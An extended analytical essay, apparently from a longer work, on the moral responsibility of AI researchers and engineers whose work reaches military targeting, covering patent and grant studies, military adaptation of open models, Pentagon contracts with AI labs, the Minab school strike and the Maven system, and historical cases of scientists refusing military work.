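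Discomfort is an uncertain guide, because some people feel none about terrible projects and others feel it about defensible ones, as a student who hates all weapons will about missile defence. It is a useful reason to look into a project, but it doesn't show that the project is wrong. The advice the students received, to improve a technology from inside, is also relevant to C, who chose to do exactly that. That advice can be right, but it doesn't address whether the technology should be built at all.

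### Who does not answer

Three students' memories cannot show how common their experience is, and Raman and colleagues don't claim to offer a general theory. To protect the people they describe, they left out details such as the type of lab, so readers can't easily check their account against anyone else's.

The larger survey has the opposite weakness. It has enough responses to support percentages, but five out of six people who received the email did not answer it. If 58% of those who answered strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 10% (0.58 × 0.17) to about 93%, because the non-respondents could have held any view.

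The true figure is unlikely to be near either end of the range. The survey probably did not attract only people with strong feelings about war, because it also covered immigration and forecasts of AI progress, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found no worrying level of bias, though respondents had published less influential work and were more likely to be academics. Senior people at companies, whose refusal would matter most to an employer, were therefore somewhat less likely to answer.

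People who never received the email are a bigger gap. Zhang and colleagues note that conference authors may under-represent researchers who work on products. A sample of such authors will include many people like D, some like A and C, and few like B, because engineers who adapt a model for a targeting platform have little reason to publish at NeurIPS, and security rules may forbid them to describe their work. Engineers like B know more than the other three about what officers do with a model.

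## Tracing AI research into patents, grants and military projects

Engineers like B rarely describe their work in public, so outsiders tracing where research ends up have to rely on documents. To connect D's memory-saving method with the strike on the courier, they would have to show that the lab trained its model with the method, that the targeting platform ran on that model, and that the officer used the platform's output. Few public documents cover more than one of these steps.

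| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A call for research proposals | What a defence ministry hoped to get | Whether anyone did the work or used it |
| A conference's list of sponsors | That firms with military customers follow the field | Whether they used any particular paper |
| A patent that cites a paper | That somebody linked the paper to an invention | Whether the invention needed the paper, and whether anyone built it |
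| A military laboratory's own paper | That its researchers tried a method or model | Whether the result left the laboratory |
| A procurement notice | That an armed force wanted to buy something | Whether a supplier delivered it, and what soldiers did with it |

Leaks and court filings can show actual use, as the Guardian's sources did for the phone calls stored on Microsoft's cloud, but they exist for only a few projects.

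### From papers to surveillance patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traces research in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, into patents. The researchers used an existing database to find patents that cited papers published at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

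Six people first read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, and 100 patents that cited them. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of information about people that the technology extracted.

| What the technology extracts | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Data on body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Data on whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
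| Data on places such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only data unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents.

To cover the whole collection, the team listed words that suggest surveillance and used a program to search the patents for them. Any patent containing at least one of the words counted as a surveillance patent. Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that patents had cited, 50% were cited by at least one surveillance patent. Of the 2,327 from the 2010s, 79% were. The number of such papers rose from about 330 to about 1,840, more than fivefold. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, 74% had most of those papers cited by surveillance patents, and the same was true of 83% of countries.

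The word list is very broad, however. It contains "surveillance" and "facial recognition", but also "street", "office", "purchase" and "hand". Applied literally, it would match a patent that says "on the other hand". The team checked a small sample of ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. A paper also counts if only one of its patents matches. If 30% of patents contained a listed word for reasons unrelated to surveillance, a paper with five patents would have an 83% chance of counting anyway (1 − 0.7⁵). The 79% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much vision research helps people to watch others.

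The close reading is better evidence, but its categories are broad too. A car that brakes for pedestrians extracts data about human bodies, just as a police camera does. Kalluri and colleagues defend this breadth by citing scholars who argue that the mere possibility of being watched makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. That argument is good for cameras in public squares but weak for cars that detect pedestrians. We also learn little about armies from the study, because the results don't separate words such as "military" and "combat" from the rest of the list.

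### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues also found language that hides the research's connection with people. One paper states that it will "simply use the term objects" for both things and human body parts. Another is framed as work on classifying objects and never mentions people in its text, but the tiny print in its first figure lists the classes "person", "people" and "person sitting". Myra Cheng, a member of the team, told 404 Media (*How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*) that this habit makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

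Some of this wording is probably innocent, since a program that draws boxes around things in a photograph detects people and bicycles in much the same way. But a researcher who tested a detector on pictures of pedestrians knew that it could find people, whatever the paper called them, and had reason to expect that somebody would use it for that.

### What a patent citation leaves out

Kalluri and colleagues checked their links by hand and found over 99% of them correct, though the database missed about a fifth of the real ones. A correct link shows that a patent cites a paper, but the invention may not have relied on that paper. Citations in patents mainly serve to mark out what is legally new about an invention. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, report surveys in which inventors said that roughly 50–70% of the scientific papers their patents cited had not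 been important to the invention. Marx and Fuegi, who built the database, point out in its favour that inventors add most citations to scientific papers, whereas lawyers and patent examiners add most citations to other patents.

Suppose three patents cite D's paper, and each citation independently has a 40% chance of reflecting real influence. Then there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that the paper influenced none of them.

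Citations also miss much of the research that patents rely on. In the surveys, 30–65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on research cited no papers. Arts and Melluso compared the wording of patents with that of scientific papers and found that patents often reuse ideas without citing the source, especially when the source is old. This matters for D because people soon stop citing a method that everyone uses. If D's method became standard, patents might cite it less often than they cite a minor paper on recognising faces.

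### What the Pentagon asked academics for

Grant documents show what a funder wanted before the research existed. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the US Department of Defense's calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023. They started with 46,175 calls from a government database, kept the department's 9,292, and discarded files that weren't PDFs, which left 7,187. They searched these by keyword, grouped the calls that recur from year to year, sorted passages by topic with a statistical model, and then read a selection closely.

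Basic research is supposed to have no particular application in view, and researchers who would refuse to work on weapons often accept military money for it. But a 2024 call for a faculty fellowship that invites "blue sky" research also requires it to relate to "long-term national security needs", and the programme aims to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, lists "field artillery targeting" as a possible use. Another call for basic research concerns an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

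The influence also ran from academics to the department. In 2017 and 2018, its calls for research proposals described deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, as too fragile for military use, and several told applicants not to propose it. Later calls treated AI as inevitable and made its failures topics for further research. New techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became fashionable at universities. The results are no less useful to the department even if, as a defender of military funding could argue, it was mostly paying academics to do what they wanted to do anyway.

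A funding call doesn't show who won the money, what the winners did with it, or whether a soldier ever used the results. Widder and colleagues chose the calls they discuss to illustrate an argument, and they describe their analysis as indicative, so it can't show what proportion of basic-research calls mention the battlefield. They write as critics of American militarism, although one of them, Gururaja, acknowledges that military money partly supports his work.

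However, a call for proposals is better evidence of what a particular researcher knew than a patent is. Applicants read the call before they start and improve their chances by explaining how their work serves the department. Someone who won a grant under the lidar call can't say they never thought about artillery. D is in a different position, unless a defence agency paid for the memory-saving work.

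Conference sponsorship is weaker evidence. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found that 29% had military ties and another 15% had surveillance ties. About 30% of the sponsors with such ties did not advertise them. One sponsor, AnyVision, an Israeli company that sells facial recognition to the Israeli authorities, paid for the prizes in a 2020 competition to make face recognition fairer across skin colours. Garcia and Katirai suggest the company might care about this because a system that misidentifies darker faces would work badly on the Arab population its customers monitor. They don't document that AnyVision used any of the entries, and they accept that their data show only correlation.

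### Open models in military hands

Evidence of use is more direct for open-weight models, because military researchers often name the model they adapted. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a paper in June 2024 on a tool called ChatBIT. They had built it on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that they retrained a version of Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records, and that the paper did not say exactly what the tool was for. Meta replied that its terms forbade military use, but it had little power to enforce them.

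In November 2024, days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The US company Scale AI built Defense Llama, which *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a model trained on military doctrine and international humanitarian law to answer questions about defence. Meta's original ban had thus mainly restricted the armed forces that were willing to respect it. Since the change, Meta's own researchers can no longer call all military use a breach of the licence, only use by armies that Meta has not approved.

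The later evidence mostly concerns Chinese organisations using Chinese models. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model in February 2025. Reuters found that about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations mentioned DeepSeek that year, according to Taiwan News (2025). But a tender is only a request, and Reuters could not discover whether anyone fulfilled another PLA tender, for robot dogs that scout in packs, according to Taipei Times (2025). The security company Recorded Future (2025) warns that organisations developing or selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well the tools work.

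In November 2026 two US congressional committees reported that the PLA had sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises the report, which lists uses from simulated cyberattacks to writing medical records and describes PLA interest in running several open models on isolated networks. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), one of the two, says people can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. The committees want to restrict Chinese models, so they have an interest in stressing the danger, but open American models can be renamed and reused in the same way.

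Keeping the weights private doesn't completely stop a model's abilities from reaching military projects. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers widely use the technique, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers in one PLA intelligence unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize military software, then used the summaries to train a domestic model meant to run inside military networks. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. If so, a distilled model may keep the abilities that A helped to build but lose the refusals that C trains into the original.

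### What D could have expected

Distillation is also the closest real counterpart to D's method, because both let people do more with less computing power. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in a public 2015 paper. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described using distillation to shrink an image model so that drones could analyse video and support targeting decisions even when communications fail. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences used it to run target recognition on field hardware in simulated naval operations. These research papers show that a published method can reach targeting research within nine years without its inventors' help or consent, but they don't show that anyone has used the results in combat.

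How much this changes what D can claim depends partly on when D published. A researcher publishing in 2018 could have read about Project Maven, but would have had little systematic evidence of how ordinary papers were used. A researcher publishing in 2026 can consult the patent study, the funding calls and the Chinese papers, and can no longer say that military use of a general method was unimaginable.

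D can still make the narrower claim that nothing about this paper suggested it was especially likely to contribute to a wrong. The tracing studies mostly support that claim. Kalluri and colleagues traced surveillance patents back to work on topics as general as computer graphics, so D took the same risk as anyone who publishes in the field.

The evidence counts more against researchers whose topics have unusually strong surveillance or military ties. In Garcia and Katirai's data, 83% of the sponsors in facial recognition had surveillance ties, while firms in video editing had few. A researcher who moves from video editing to facial recognition is therefore taking a risk that is clear from the available evidence, and so is one who answers a call that mentions artillery. If D had chosen the memory problem because an army wanted to run large models on its vehicles, D's position would be much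 closer to B's.

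## What is known of military use of general-purpose models

Large AI labs have signed contracts with armies, so their staff don't need to search patents or tenders to learn whether an army uses their model. The contracts are strong evidence of what the labs promised, but weak evidence of what officers did with the models afterwards. The best sources on that are investigators who publish under their own names, and they mostly establish where missiles fell and who died. Nearly everything known about what happened inside the targeting software comes from unnamed officials who spoke to newspapers. Those officials may know the most, but they have careers to protect, and their accounts conflict.

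### What the labs agreed to do

The terms of the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were largely hidden until The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out, through a lawsuit. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

The contracts cover much more than software sales. The military can give the labs test datasets and briefings on its missions, partly to inform what the labs develop and release. In return, the labs advise on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own future models, and send engineers and policy experts to exercises that simulate real situations. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and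 autonomous systems.

That aim complicates A's claim to work on a general product. If a lab uses military test data to decide which weaknesses to fix first, some of its general research also meets a military request, and the researcher who does it may never find out. The contracts allow this but don't show that it happened.

The terms for classified networks came in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to sign without its two prohibitions. OpenAI has published part of its agreement, which lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits. The agreement bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out to Hegseth in July that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The department's policy, a 2023 directive, calls for "appropriate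 levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asked him how the department decides what is appropriate.

OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes won't loosen them. Its firmer protection is that the model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on board. That seems right for a drone that must act without a connection, but a model in the cloud can still help choose the target before the drone takes off.

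A clause added on 2 March bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. A human ordered the strike on the courier and the victims were foreigners, so none of these limits would have stopped it, and the only relevant protection was the word "lawful".

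The military also wanted to minimise the refusals that C trains into models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that called for special models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the department removed it, and the department says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. In the agreement of 27 February, the government blacked out everything under the same heading. So the military asked for such a model, but there is no proof that it got one.

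The agreements of 1 May are the least transparent. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including Oracle, which some early reports left out. It promises "lawful operational use" and mentions no limits. Warren complained that the department had told Congress nothing more about the terms. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that one supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

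| Supplier | Known limits on classified use | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lawful purposes; partial limits on autonomous weapons, surveillance of Americans and some automated decisions | By its own account, it runs its own classifiers and has cleared staff involved |
| Google | Lawful purposes; reportedly no veto | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Its earlier terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Very little; it cannot read Claude Gov's risk scores |
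| xAI, now part of SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown |

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, doubts whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor these systems, because many of them are proprietary. It adds that the department has sharply cut its own testing of major weapons and its assessment of risks to civilians. Suppliers that cannot see how their models are used may therefore be relying on the Pentagon for monitoring it is not equipped to do.

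### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) collected accounts from survivors and parents. The school had just announced that it was closing because war had begun, and many parents were still on their way. A surviving teacher said that the second missile struck less than a minute after the first. Many families could identify their children only by a sock, a bag or a DNA test.

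The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an analysis of satellite images showing that the school was inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack also hit 12 other structures in the Guard's compound, and concluded that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions. The school served families with close ties to the Guard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the children were still civilians.

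Early reports put the death toll as high as 175. Iranian officials first reported 168, and in April the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has since identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The UN's fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The remaining differences are too small to affect judgements about responsibility.

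The United States has admitted little. In March an unnamed official told reporters that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, 2026). By June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and that Central Command, which ran the war, has held on to it (Egypt Independent, 2026). The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its finding did not address whoever supplied the software.

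### Maven and Claude

Officers chose targets with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military. They can plan a strike in a single program by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

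There is good evidence that Claude was part of Maven. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Its role there is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both reports could be true if officers turned many points of interest into targets. But the whole platform helped to strike about 1,000 targets that day, so The Decoder may have credited Claude with the work of every program in Maven.

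Reports about the mistake have changed over time. In March officials told The New York Times that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and more likely to be human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people working from outdated information. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, said an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that investigators found the note had gone unread and that the military's systems didn't share data.

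EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review later told Bloomberg. They said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

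The headline of Erfan's (2026) newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, made a stronger claim than Bloomberg's sources did. The newsletter's summary also lists flawed intelligence and outdated satellite images among the causes.

### What the model may have contributed

These reports don't settle whether Claude had anything to do with the school appearing on the list. They leave at least three possibilities open.

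| What may have happened | The model's part in this strike | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Other software or staff took the site straight from the old record | None directly, though the model may have speeded up the campaign as a whole | The officials who blamed human error in March |
| The model worked from the old record when it identified the site | It repeated an error and may have made it look checked | Bloomberg's account of the recommendation, which concerns Maven and doesn't single out Claude |
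| The model had newer information and overlooked it | It made an error of its own | None in these reports |

In the second case the model would have contributed to the deaths but might not have made a difference, because officers who looked up the same record by hand might have picked the same building. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) places Minab in a series of earlier American mistakes. Without the help of a language model, the US military killed at least 42 people in a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan and ten civilians, seven of them children, in a 2021 strike.

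But a faster process leaves less time to catch mistakes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a specialist had spent only ten minutes checking each one, the work would have taken about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock. Planners may have chosen many of the sites before the war, but someone still had to check whether the old information was right. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre had shrunk from 40 staff to nine during 2025. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. O'Connor's other sources say that the software mostly worked as programmed and that people may not have been able to keep up.

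Defenders of military AI can reply that Minab shows why armies need better models. The warning was in a note that nobody read, and a model that is good at following long documents might have found it. Central Command has reportedly expanded its use of AI to check intelligence since the strike (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026). A's work could therefore save lives if officers use it to check targets more carefully, but A has no say in whether they instead use the time saved to attack more targets, which could kill more people.

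### The human who decided

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He argued that the use had not broken the company's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). In October David Petraeus, a retired US general, also said he believed that a person had made the final call, though he did not claim to have seen the Pentagon's findings. Bloomberg's sources likewise described Maven as informing a human decision.

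They are probably right about the human, but the human's decision protects the suppliers less than Amodei's answer suggests, because a later choice protects earlier contributors mainly when it is well informed. Unlike the officer in the courier case, whoever approved the strike on the school probably thought it was a military building, and may have thought so partly because the software had recommended it. An engineer in B's position who designed the list without showing how old each record was would have more to answer for in Minab than in the courier case.

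Amodei could rule out a breach without knowing what Claude had done because the policy required only that a human make the decision, which the military's normal procedure already ensures. A company can't detect a faulty targeting process with a rule it can apply without knowing the facts. Amodei's ignorance is believable, since Anthropic cannot see how officers use the model on classified networks. However, the 2025 contracts provided for briefings on operational missions, so the company had a way to ask.

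### Testing a model on the same kind of target

In November 2026 the company Vals AI published a test of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69–72% of simulated trials. The 72% figure comes from simulations styled as a video game, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026).

This result does not show what an older version inside Maven did in February. Its importance also depends on what information the model had. If the only evidence was an old "naval base" label, a careful officer might have made the same mistake just as often. If the material showed a playground and a separate entrance, the result is much worse. The useful comparison would be with trained officers given the same material and the same amount of time.

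The test weakens one excuse a lab might give, that it could not have known how its model would behave in a targeting room because the real uses are secret. An outside company built a plausible version of the task without access to any secrets, and a lab could do the same before agreeing to a contract. Someone in C's position would be well placed to propose this.

### Other reported uses

Evidence of other uses is thinner. Defense One (2026) mentions reports that US leaders used Anthropic's tools, including Claude, to help plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The investigative journalist Jack Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA and Australia's intelligence assessment agency since at least late 2023, and that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command. These reports identify the customers but not what the models did for them. Amodei has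 said publicly that he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

Israel's armed forces relied on American companies before the war with Iran. The Altoona Mirror reported that US technology firms helped Israel track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, and that civilian deaths soared. This does not show that the tools caused the rise in deaths, because Israel was also dropping far more bombs, and better tracking could in principle reduce mistakes. The best-documented case is still the storage of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, which the company partly confirmed. It involved storage and AI services bought by a known military customer, so it is a closer precedent for a lab's sales team than for a researcher like A.

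### What the staff can now know

Reports in March 2026 that US commanders used Claude for "target identification" gave staff at Anthropic good reason to think that their model helps to choose whom the military attacks. Before then, an employee at one of these labs could have believed that the military mostly used its models for paperwork. The department does use AI for much ordinary work, and it says 1.3 million of its personnel have used its general AI platform. Since 1 May, staff at the other suppliers have known that their companies accepted "lawful operational use" on classified networks, but not whether officers use their particular model to choose targets.

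They can also revise their estimates. In the earlier example, A expected 2,000 strikes in five years, with one in 1,000 clearly unlawful. The United States hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and at A's rate about 13 of those attacks would have been clearly unlawful. One well-documented school strike is not enough to confirm or refute that rate, but there were far more strikes than A expected. A also knows that this customer had cut its civilian protection staff and had not published its findings eight months after the school strike.

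No one without a security clearance can know which strikes involved their model, or whether it made any of them better or worse. Engineers like B may know more if their company sends them to the commands that run operations. Managers can learn things that A and C can't, because they negotiate the terms and their companies may receive briefings from the military. An employee who wants to know what the model did in Minab can therefore start by asking managers what they have asked the Pentagon.

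## What happened when scientists and engineers refused

Some scientists and engineers have turned down military work, resigned over it or organised colleagues against it. People who say that someone else would do the work predict that such refusals achieve nothing. We can check that prediction against a few well-known cases.

### Rotblat, Wiener and the missile-defence pledges

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying, and he left the laboratory at Los Alamos. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds. His colleagues tested a bomb about seven months later.

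Rotblat's refusal had little chance to influence his colleagues. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and that he had agreed to tell his colleagues he was leaving for a personal reason, his worry about his wife in Poland. His decision had more effect later, when he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

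Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, refused to send an engineer working on guided missiles a copy of a paper he had written for the US government during the Second World War. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal in January 1947. He added that he would not publish future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he admitted that the government owned the wartime paper and could supply a copy without him, and work on guided missiles went on.

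The computer scientist David Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work as such. In 1985 he resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He argued that nobody could write software reliable enough for the shield, because nobody could test it under real conditions before the first attack. Several thousand academics also pledged not to seek or accept money from the programme. Its officials said they still had more applicants than they could fund. The government spent about $30 billion on the programme and never deployed the shield.

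The pledges probably did not cause that outcome, since the Cold War ended and the technology fell short of its promises. But Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and opponents there could cite the scientists. The panel could replace Parnas, but that would not answer his argument. So a public refusal that gives a technical reason can matter even when the person refusing is easy to replace.

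### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have computers identify people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. By the spring of 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's involvement, and about a dozen had resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

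Days later Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

Google's employees changed what their company did, but other companies continued the work on Maven, so the excuse that someone else would do it was correct as a prediction. The contract still had nine months to run when Google announced that it would not renew, which gave the Pentagon time to find other suppliers. Google then let another company use its ordinary cloud services for some of the work. Palantir went on to build the Maven Smart System, which officers used to choose targets in Iran.

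Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, complained that the protesters ignored the lives the technology might save. If he was right, the protest kept Google's engineers away from a useful project without stopping its harmful uses. The engineers also lost any influence over the system Palantir built. Nobody can say whether Google's version would have handled an outdated record of a school better.

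In July 2018 many AI researchers also signed a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support such work by others. The 5,218 people who have signed include Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

Google's own list of banned uses lasted more than six years, longer than most critics would have guessed. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. The list had some effect until then, though outsiders can identify few projects that it stopped. The employees who won the list had no power to keep it, because the managers who adopted it could also delete it.

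### Anthropic's two limits

In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its model for a new military platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei opposed autonomous weapons because, he said, Claude could not yet do the job reliably, an argument similar to Parnas's against missile defence. He also argued that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

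On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. The second threat is hard to reconcile with the first, as the judge, Rita Lin, later noted. The second threat also casts doubt on his remark about other vendors, because the government would have little reason to compel a supplier it could easily replace.

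Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The refusal cost Anthropic business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. In its memorandum justifying the designation, the department even held it against the company that someone at Anthropic had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation,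 although Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The company sued in two courts because the government had used two different procurement laws. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

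Anthropic lost its case in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

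On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Defenders of the government say the company wanted too much control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. This is a fair point about conditional sales, since a commander needs to know before an operation what the software will do. Michael also claimed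 that Anthropic had wanted officers to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. But Amodei had offered to withdraw, and the government went well beyond accepting that offer.

The technology industry worries about what the decision means for other companies. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications firms, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

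### Who signed instead

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline passed. Google's followed two months later, just before the department's agreements of 1 May. Michael called the new deals a "counterstatement" to the dispute and said the department would never again rely on a single AI provider. Anthropic's refusal may have weakened later refusals, because the department now has more suppliers.

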